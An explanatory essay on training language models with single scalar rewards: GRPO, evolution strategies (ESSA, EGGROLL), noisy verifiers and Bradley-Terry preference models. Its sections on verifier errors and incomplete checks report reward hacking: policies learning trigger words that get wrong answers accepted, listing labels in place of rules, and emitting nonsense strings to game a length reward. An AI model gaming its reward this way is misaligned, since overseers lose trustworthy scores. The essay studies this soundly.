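# The limits of optimising a single score for subjective and sparse feedback in language model alignment

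## How language models are trained on a single score

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but pretraining does not favour helpful replies over rambling ones, so developers usually add two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example answers, which teaches it the form of a decent reply. In the next stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

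The score is a single number, which researchers call the reward in reinforcement learning and fitness in evolutionary search. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The optimiser uses only the score, which is convenient because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good in a form that a training algorithm could use. However, the qualities people value in an answer can influence this stage of training only if they affect the score.

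### One training step

For example, a prompt might ask "What is 17 times 24?", which has the known answer 408. The policy writes four answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A short program extracts the final figure from each answer and compares it with 408. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule for its training runs. A reward that comes from a check against a known answer, a test or a rule is called a verifiable reward. If only the third answer is right, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

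The optimiser now has to turn four scores into a change of parameters. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. GRPO then shifts the parameters so that the tokens of the right answer become more probable after that prompt and the tokens of the wrong ones less so. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage. A wrong solution with nine sound lines and one slip counts against all ten lines, and only further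 samples can sort out which line was to blame. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer version, with a model that scores each step of a solution, on the ground that one reward at the end may not be enough for complex problems.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second model requires.

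GRPO limits each training step in two ways. It compares the new probability of each token with the old one and gives no further credit once their ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1. It also subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each answer and the reference model's. It is zero if the two models agree everywhere and grows as their probabilities diverge. The *DeepSeekMath* runs drew 64 answers per question and gave the penalty a weight of 0.04.

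No program can check the replies to a prompt such as "My sister has stopped answering my messages. What should I do?" Developers therefore collect preference labels, each of which records that a rater preferred one answer to another, and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, and the Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer, including those no person has read.

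Suppose the reward model gives four replies to the message about the sister scores of 2.1, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.6. The advantages are then 1.04, 0.69, −0.17 and −1.55. GRPO has no separate procedure for matters of taste, so the rest of the step is exactly the same as before. *OR Else* (2026) gives the same formula for reward-model scores, with a small constant in the divisor to avoid division by zero.

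Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how far apart the scores are. Had the reward model scored the four replies 1.56, 1.54, 1.49 and 1.41, a tenth of the spread, the advantages would have been the same. A reward model that barely distinguishes the replies therefore influences the policy as much as one that separates them widely. The division has a related effect on questions with checkable answers. A right answer has an advantage of about 7.9 if it is the only one among 64, but 1 if half the answers are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. It also reports a proposal to drop the divisor, which would give less weight to hard questions where a few attempts succeed. When all answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the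 policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A learned score need not be subjective. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model in its GRPO runs, but trained that model on labels from a rule that checked whether the answer was correct.

### Changing the model instead of the answers

GRPO keeps the model fixed while it samples, and compares different answers. An evolution strategy (ES) makes many slightly different copies of the model and compares the copies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, described the basic version and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. The optimiser draws $n$ sets of random numbers, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_n$, each with one entry per parameter. It adds each set, scaled by a small factor $\sigma$, to the current parameters $\theta$, which gives $n$ variants of the model. Each variant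 does the task and receives a fitness $F_i$. The new parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In words, the optimiser adds up all the random perturbations and gives each a weight equal to the fitness it produced.

A model with one parameter shows why this works. Suppose the parameter is 5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Perturbations of +1 and −1, scaled by $\sigma$, move the parameter to 5.1 and 4.9, where the fitness is 0.62 and 0.58. Multiplying each fitness by its perturbation and adding the results gives 0.04, and dividing by $n\sigma = 0.2$ gives 0.2. This is the slope of the fitness around 5, and because it is positive, the optimiser increases the parameter. The optimiser needs only the perturbations and fitness scores to estimate the slope, whereas GRPO needs backpropagation, the calculation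 that traces how each parameter contributed to the output.

Since the update doesn't depend on anything inside the model, processors need to exchange very little information. Salimans and colleagues spread the work over up to 1,440 processors. The processors shared their random seeds in advance, so each could regenerate the others' perturbations and had to send only its own variant's fitness.

ESSA, the method behind the caution discussed below, uses a more elaborate evolution strategy called covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES). *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the procedure. The optimiser draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess and ranks them by score. The new guess is a weighted average of the better candidates, with the largest weight on the best. The optimiser then stretches the distribution along directions that have produced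 better scores. It lengthens its steps when successive moves point the same way and shortens them when they cancel out.

Each candidate's weight in that average depends only on its rank. Four candidates with fitness 0.62, 0.61, 0.40 and 0.10 produce the same update as the same four with 0.99, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Hansen writes that the algorithm depends only on "*the ranking* of function values". This is an advantage for a score with an arbitrary scale, such as a reward model's, because one extremely high value cannot dominate the update. Salimans and colleagues replaced fitness values with ranks for the same reason. However, *LM-CMA* (2015) states that comparison-based methods in general resist noise only as long as the noise does not change the comparisons between the candidates that matter.

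### How ESSA searches

Random perturbation works poorly with billions of parameters because nearly every random direction is useless. *ESSA* (Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment), by Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by searching over very few numbers. The method starts after an ordinary SFT stage that trains low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which hold far fewer numbers.

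ESSA then uses singular value decomposition to split each thin matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, called a singular value. It freezes the directions and uses CMA-ES to adjust only the strengths. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 28 layers, four adapted matrices in each layer and two thin matrices of rank 8 in each adapter, that leaves 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 numbers to search. This assumes that SFT has already found useful directions and that better behaviour mostly requires strengthening some and weakening others.

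Each candidate is a complete language model with slightly altered strengths. It answers a batch of prompts, the scorer marks the answers, and the candidate receives a single fitness score. Korotyshova and colleagues report that a processor returns only a 32-bit seed and a 32-bit reward for each evaluation. This makes training fast, and ESSA was competitive with GRPO on mathematics. However, the 32-bit reward is the only information the optimiser receives about how a candidate behaved across the whole batch.

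### How much of the feedback reaches the optimiser

The methods differ in what a single score belongs to and in what they do with it.

| | GRPO | Basic ES | CMA-ES in ESSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Answers to one prompt | All the model's parameters | Singular values of the adapters |
| What receives a score | One answer | One model variant | One model variant |
| What enters the update | Distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations | The fitness itself | The variant's place in the ranking |

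One ESSA run on mathematics used 24 candidates and batches of 300 prompts. If each candidate gives one answer per prompt, a generation produces 7,200 scored answers. Averaging reduces these to one score per candidate, and CMA-ES uses only the order of those 24 scores.

The information lost by averaging scores hardly matters for arithmetic, because a candidate that gets more sums right is better. It matters more for conversation, where people want different things. Suppose half the prompts in a batch come from people who want blunt advice and half from people who want a gentle hearing. A candidate that is blunt with everybody averages 0.9 on the first half and 0.3 on the second, while a candidate that is bland with everybody scores 0.6 throughout. Both have a fitness of 0.6. Averaging removes the disagreement within the batch before the update begins, so the optimiser cannot distinguish a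 model that suits only some users from one that is mediocre for all of them.

GRPO keeps more of the information in the scores for individual prompts. Blunt answers earn positive advantages on some prompts and gentle answers earn them on others, so the policy can learn to treat the two kinds of prompt differently if the wording gives a clue. ES could arrive at the same behaviour, because a candidate that was blunt or gentle as required would have the highest average score, 0.9. But a random perturbation has to produce that candidate first, and ES doesn't use the scores for individual prompts to guide the search. Neither optimiser receives information about disagreement between raters over the same answer to the same prompt, because the reward model has already merged their opinions into one score.

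ES does not require such large batches either. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that ESSA and a similar method use on the order of a hundred perturbations per update and collect hundreds of answers for each, largely to keep the processors busy. ESSA's averaging is therefore a choice made to suit the hardware. The paper's own method, EGGROLL, reduces the compute needed for perturbations enough that every answer can come from a different variant. In any version of ES, however, the score belongs to a whole model variant, so it takes many samples to distinguish a good perturbation from a lucky prompt.

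### The caution of July 2025

At the end of the first version of their paper, in July 2025, Korotyshova and colleagues wrote that their method, ESSA, does very well on tasks with a clear reward based on accuracy. But they warned that its reliance on directly optimising a scalar fitness "may limit its applicability to subjective or sparse feedback scenarios", such as human preference in open dialogue. As future work, they proposed extending ESSA to feedback that is noisy, adversarial or given by people during training (human-in-the-loop), and exploring richer fitness functions for subjective aims.

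The authors stated this limitation without experimental evidence. All the experiments in that version were on mathematics, so they could not have shown whether ESSA works on preferences. A later version adds tests on preference scores and lists other limitations instead, such as the burden of scoring so many answers.

Taken literally, the warning applies to GRPO with a reward model as well as to ESSA, because both optimise a scalar. If the problem is compressing preferences into one number, switching from evolution to gradients will not solve it, though ESSA's coarser scores may well make it worse.

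The warning refers to "subjective" and "sparse" feedback, and the plans for future work also mention "noisy" feedback. These are different defects, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

Feedback is subjective when careful raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. For example, if a man tells an assistant that his father has died, one rater might find the reply warm and another might find it presumptuous. Asking a thousand more raters would give a precise estimate of how opinion divides, but those in the minority would still not be mistaken. A middling average rating could mean that everyone was lukewarm or that half were moved and half were put off, and a developer would want to respond differently to each case.

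Label noise is random error in raters' answers. For example, a tired rater comparing two lentil soup recipes might pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, even though the rater's preferences haven't changed. More labels help because random errors tend to cancel in an average, so a single averaged score is a sensible remedy for label noise.

Feedback is sparse when it covers few conversations, or comes only once at the end of a long one. For example, a couple might spend forty messages planning a holiday with an assistant and click a thumbs-up at the end, while the next nine users leave without rating anything. The late thumbs-up should be less of a problem for ES than the warning implies. Salimans and colleagues count tolerance of delayed rewards among its strengths, because ES scores whole episodes and the variance of its estimate does not grow with the number of steps. The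 missing ratings are a harder problem. Salimans and colleagues also note that ES can improve a model only if some variants score better than others, and variants that nobody rates all get the same score. GRPO also stops learning in this case, because equal scores produce advantages of zero.

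## Why a single score works when answers can be checked

In arithmetic, a single score leaves out very little, because a model with a higher score gets more sums right. Checking the same answer again gives the same result, so nobody has to decide whose opinion counts. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) contrasts tasks like this with those that have subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity.

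Sampling error remains, but averaging over more problems reduces it. Suppose one candidate in an evolution strategy would solve 70% of all problems of a certain kind and another would solve 74%. If each attempts 300 randomly chosen problems, its score will typically differ from its true accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, and the better candidate will score higher about 86% of the time. With 1,200 problems each, that rises to more than 98%. Giving both candidates the same problems usually makes the comparison even more reliable, because neither can get an easier set.

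A score this close to the goal also remains useful as training continues. Mittal and colleagues trained small models on mathematics with two different rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for any answer to which the original model gave a high probability. With the reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when training was stopped early and 66.9% at the end. With the probability reward, it scored 63.5% with early stopping but 19.6% at the end, because the most probable answers tended to be short and the policy drifted towards them.

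### Results on mathematics and instructions

The later revision of ESSA compares several training methods on two checkable tasks. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems with numerical answers. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Korotyshova and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B for IFEval, and averaged the results of the trained models over five runs.

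| Method | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.723 | 0.451 |
| GRPO on low-rank adapters | 0.823 | 0.483 |
| ESSA | 0.867 | 0.555 |
| GRPO on all parameters, without SFT | 0.870 | 0.692 |

ESSA clearly learned from one number per candidate. It beat GRPO on adapters, but the lead is less impressive because ESSA used 489,600 scored answers on GSM8K and GRPO used 184,320. In a separate comparison with smaller adapters and about 200,000 scored answers for each method, ESSA reached 0.853 and GRPO 0.847, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On IFEval, ESSA used about 1.76 million scored answers, 14 times as many as GRPO. A program can mark a million replies cheaply, but a developer who had to pay people to read them could not train this way.

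GRPO on all parameters did much better than ESSA on IFEval. The GRPO run also skipped SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ESSA tuning only a few thousand numbers.

Korotyshova and colleagues also tried other optimisers in ESSA's small search space. On GSM8K, a plain evolution strategy scored 0.893, above the 0.867 of CMA-ES. Even random search, which usually tries random settings and keeps the best, scored 0.842, higher than GRPO on adapters. Random search fell further behind on the harder MATH-500 problems, scoring 0.636 against 0.736 for the plain evolution strategy. On an easy task with a clear score, much of ESSA's success therefore seems to come from searching a small space after SFT, and the sophistication of CMA-ES seems to matter less.

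*Evolution Strategies at Scale* perturbs every parameter of the model instead of restricting the search to a small space. Its main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With only 30 variants per step, the method improved on the untrained models by 36.4% on average across Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 17.9% for PPO and 21.3% for GRPO with groups of eight. All three methods used the same total number of scored answers. The result is more convincing because the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same evolution strategies settings throughout.

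Sarkar and colleagues found a similar advantage for EGGROLL on Countdown. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model with each method on the same hardware for the same time, and EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy against 23% for GRPO. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model that leaves a lot of memory free during generation, so EGGROLL could produce 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. The result therefore reflects how fast each method generates answers as well as how much it learns from each one.

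On a standard transformer, Qwen3-4B-Base, the advantage disappeared. EGGROLL raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average that another research group had reported for reinforcement learning in a matched setup. EGGROLL scored higher on MATH-500 (75.8% against 67.4%) and lower on MinervaMath (31.3% against 40.1%). *DART-ES* (2026) also reports a close result on GSM8K, where standard ES averaged 72.07% over five models and GRPO averaged 73.26%. These results make it hard to maintain that one score per variant carries too little information for learning mathematics, though they don't establish that evolution beats gradients.

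### When every answer gets the same score

The smallest model in the Countdown experiments had 0.5 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO both left it at 0.3% accuracy, while ES brought it to 14.4%. A likely reason is that GRPO learns from a prompt only if some answers pass and others fail. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers, the chance that all of them get the same score is

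$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight answers is all correct or all wrong, and so gives GRPO no training signal, is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but 85% when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98. GRPO therefore gets little training signal from prompts that the policy nearly always fails, and progressively less from those it has almost mastered.

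In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even with a correct checker. They describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters these groups out. Filtering stops them from taking up space in a training batch, but it can't teach the policy to solve the prompts it always fails. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same limit in a mathematical model of GRPO, where a policy with no chance of answering a prompt correctly never gains one, however long it trains.

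ES is less affected by this problem because it compares variants over a whole batch. A prompt that every variant fails adds zero to every score, and the remaining prompts can still separate good variants from bad ones. A perturbation may also produce a variant that solves a prompt the current model would almost never solve, whereas GRPO depends on the current model happening to solve it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* proposes this explanation for the result on the small model. It's plausible, though the experiment did not isolate it from other differences between the methods.

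### When the checker makes random mistakes

Even a checker for mathematics can be wrong. It might be looking for "0.5" and reject "1/2", or it might extract the wrong number from a long answer. Let $a$ be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A model with accuracy $p$ then has an expected score of

$$ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)p$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.660 and a model that is right 74% of the time scores 0.692. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. This holds for any two accuracies as long as $a$ is greater than $b$, because the score then rises linearly with accuracy. CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, so with enough problems it would make the same choice as with a perfect checker.

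The drawback is that the gap between the two models shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. With 300 problems each, the better model now scores higher about 80% of the time instead of 86%. The developer would need roughly 1.7 times as many problems to get back to 86%.

Rad and colleagues derived the corresponding result for GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes $b$, and the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is $(a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. At 70% accuracy, the errors in the example reduce this difference from 2.18 to 1.69. Accuracy rises if $a-b$, known as Youden's index, is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. In this idealised analysis, random errors change how long training takes but not its final result.

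To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. Training did switch from improving the model to harming it where $a-b$ crossed zero. But real training runs stop after a fixed time, so slower learning can also mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi's compilation of the results gives a final score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With $a-b$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

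Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $a-b$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case, so it leaves out something about the model or the training setup.

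The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread across groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that, on programming tasks, reversing every score in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of scores individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This makes sense if each update depends on comparisons within a group, because reversing whole groups leaves at least 85% of them untouched, whereas reversing individual scores would put at least one false score in about 57% of groups if each group has eight answers.

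If all eight answers in a group are wrong but the checker accepts one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and makes it more probable. Random errors will favour a different wrong answer next time, so their effects tend to cancel over many groups.

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can also correct the score by subtracting $b$ and dividing by $a-b$, which turns 0.660 back into 0.70. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, added corrections based on the two error rates to a GRPO pipeline, and reasoning improved under both artificial and real checker errors. The same subtraction and division would not help ESSA, because applying them to every candidate would leave the ranking unchanged.

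### When the mistakes depend on the answer

The calculation above assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model. A third model might be right only 65% of the time but write its wrong answers in a style that gets 30% of them past the checker. Its score would be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.69, which beats the 70% model's 0.660 and almost ties with the 74% model. Testing on more problems would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

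An optimiser can now raise the score by solving more problems or by getting more wrong answers accepted. For the 70% model, getting 20% of wrong answers accepted instead of 10% adds 0.03 to the score, as much as solving another 3.75% of the problems. If the style is easier to learn than the mathematics, training will probably favour the style.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic tasks and deliberately broken checkers, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. With a sound checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger word that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did no such damage, because the policy gained too little from using it. The harm depended on how much an answer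 gained from the trigger and how often the policy already used it at the start of training, and a checker's overall error rate on a fixed set of answers measures neither of these.

Ordinary checkers also make errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. One such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Such rejections are fairly benign, since a policy can learn the expected format without getting worse at mathematics. But one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which rewards sloppy arithmetic on large numbers. A language model used as a checker on MATH-500 rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gave a policy much more to exploit.

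Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested such judge models on questions about medicine, law and finance, where answers are only partly checkable. Each question comes with a list of written criteria, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. They screened 52 judge models, chose 12 and trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on their verdicts. Three costlier models then graded the trained models and provided the reference verdicts against which each judge was compared. Agreement was measured by F1, which is 1 when a judge agrees perfectly with the reference and falls when it passes criteria that an answer doesn't meet or misses criteria that it does.

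Training with very poor judges made models worse. The smallest Qwen3 model ended up well below its starting score after training on verdicts from LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions. Above that level, a judge's F1 did not reliably predict how well the trained model would do. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on these questions. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best, but the one trained with Qwen3 8B as its own judge finished below its untrained baseline. This would make sense if the kind of errors a judge makes matters more than how many it makes, although Plesner and colleagues did not test which errors caused the difference.

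Averaged over the three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge came within 1 point of training with the best judge tested and achieved 95% of the available improvement. On a sample of medical questions, Gemma cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds. The final grades also came from language models, which may make the same errors as the judges. The study supports using a cheap judge after a trial run, but it doesn't show that errors in the reward are harmless.

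### What a correct check can leave out

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still miss part of the task. The usual check in mathematics covers only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel gets full marks. A program that counts bullet points can confirm that a reply has the three the user requested, but it can't check whether they make sense.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule to classify a set of examples. The checker tests only whether the answer gives each example the right label. Models rewarded for passing this check learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Gaps in a check sometimes do less harm. Gupta and Joshi also cover a study by Zhang and colleagues in which incomplete tests for computer programs inflated the training reward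 by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

A score for single answers also doesn't measure variety. Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with EGGROLL on mathematics problems and sampled four answers to each. The model converged on one final answer per problem when fitness depended on whether a single answer was right, but the number of different answers grew when fitness depended on whether at least one of the four was right. The better score depends on whether the user will see one answer or can check several.

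*Evolution Strategies at Scale* includes a simple example of an incomplete score. The researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B Instruct to give shorter answers, so they rewarded it for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", a reference answer was "Red", but any other three characters would have earned the same reward. With no KL penalty or a very small one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, and a larger penalty prevented this. ES produced no nonsense in its four runs at each setting, even without a penalty, although its reward did not measure correctness either.

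## What is lost when preferences are turned into a score

For prompts such as the message about the silent sister, a reward model has to turn many preference labels into one number for each answer. This works well if people want the same thing and disagree only through carelessness. If they want different things, the number also depends on which answers the developer happened to compare and how the training formula combines the labels.

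### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true score $r(x,y)$, and that raters perceive it with some random error. A rater who compares two answers picks whichever seems better at that moment. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the standard derivation. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

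$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two responses' scores to calculate the probability that a person prefers the first to the second. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1.1 gives 75% and 3 gives 95%.

Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. If a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that label is

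$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used this loss for one of their 70-billion-parameter reward models. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.29 if the preferred answer leads by 1.1 and 1.39 if it trails by 1.1. When 75 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the total loss is lowest with a lead of log 3, or about 1.1, because the predicted share then matches the observed one. A larger lead would reduce the loss on the 75 labels but increase it by more on the other 25.

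The model assumes that each answer has one score, the same for everybody. It therefore treats a 75–25 split as random error around a shared opinion. The split could equally come from two opposing camps that each answer consistently, and the fitted score would be identical. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, connect this approach to a tradition that treats people's judgements as noisy estimates of a common truth. That is reasonable for guesses about the weight of an ox, but Ge and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit alignment, where people can disagree because they have different values.

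The model also requires preferences to have a consistent order and margins that fit together. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so under the model the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. Real raters might split 80–20 on A and C without contradicting themselves. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that in such cases training only finds the closest approximation.

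Because the formula uses only differences between scores, a developer could add 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing any prediction. The labels compare answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell from them whether a good reply about the sister deserves a higher score than a good reply about soup. In practice a single network scores all prompts, and its scores include some constant for each prompt that the labels don't determine. GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the group's mean. In ESSA, the constants add the same amount to every candidate's fitness as long as all candidates answer the same prompts, but would act as random error if the prompts differed between candidates.

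ESSA averages scores over a batch, so prompts with larger gaps between scores can count more. A 95–5 split in preferences produces a gap of 2.9, while a 60–40 split produces a gap of 0.4. A prompt where nearly everyone prefers the tidier layout can therefore count about seven times as much as one where people disagree about something important. GRPO largely avoids this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores.

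### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group might value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. The average value across everyone is then 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. But if all raters reliably choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B. The labels would be the same if the second group's preference were ten times stronger or ten times weaker.

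*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks the students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families. Most are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a little reading but could prevent a poorer student from attending college.

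The students' income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. It can include a rater's values, mood or instructions. The researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to test the effect of instructions. Half of its labels record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on all the labels. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

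| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. A harmful reply often earned a high score because it was helpful, although raters judging harmlessness would have rejected it. The developer never chose how much helpfulness could make up for harm.

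Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out when a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average value to people. It does if the deviations from the average are independent, have the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Ordinary careless errors can meet these conditions. The deviations in the first example don't, because the same people who dislike A love B. The researchers then proved that changing the formula can't always fix the problem, because the data can lack the necessary information. If raters always choose what they prefer and their context stays hidden, no fixed procedure can recover the order of average values in every case, even with unlimited comparisons.

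However, raters who sometimes choose at random do reveal something about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows a private Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference in value is multiplied by a number $\beta$ that measures how decisive people are. With $\beta = 5$, the 60% who slightly prefer A would choose it only 62% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B would choose B more than 99% of the time. A's win rate falls to 38%, and the fit correctly ranks B first. With $\beta = 50$, even the slight preference decides nearly every choice, so A's win rate returns to 60%. Labels from decisive raters can therefore contain less information about strength than labels from hesitant ones.

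Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best average value that any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that comparisons are unlimited in number. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

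for some population. With $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so there is a population for which the method achieves no more than about 39% of the best average value. Maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over answers instead of scoring them, come close to this limit.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on preference labels and then optimises a policy against it, has a worse guarantee. Its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$ when nothing keeps the policy near the reference model. With a limit on the KL divergence, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no bound if the developer samples the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't predict how much value an ordinary chatbot loses.

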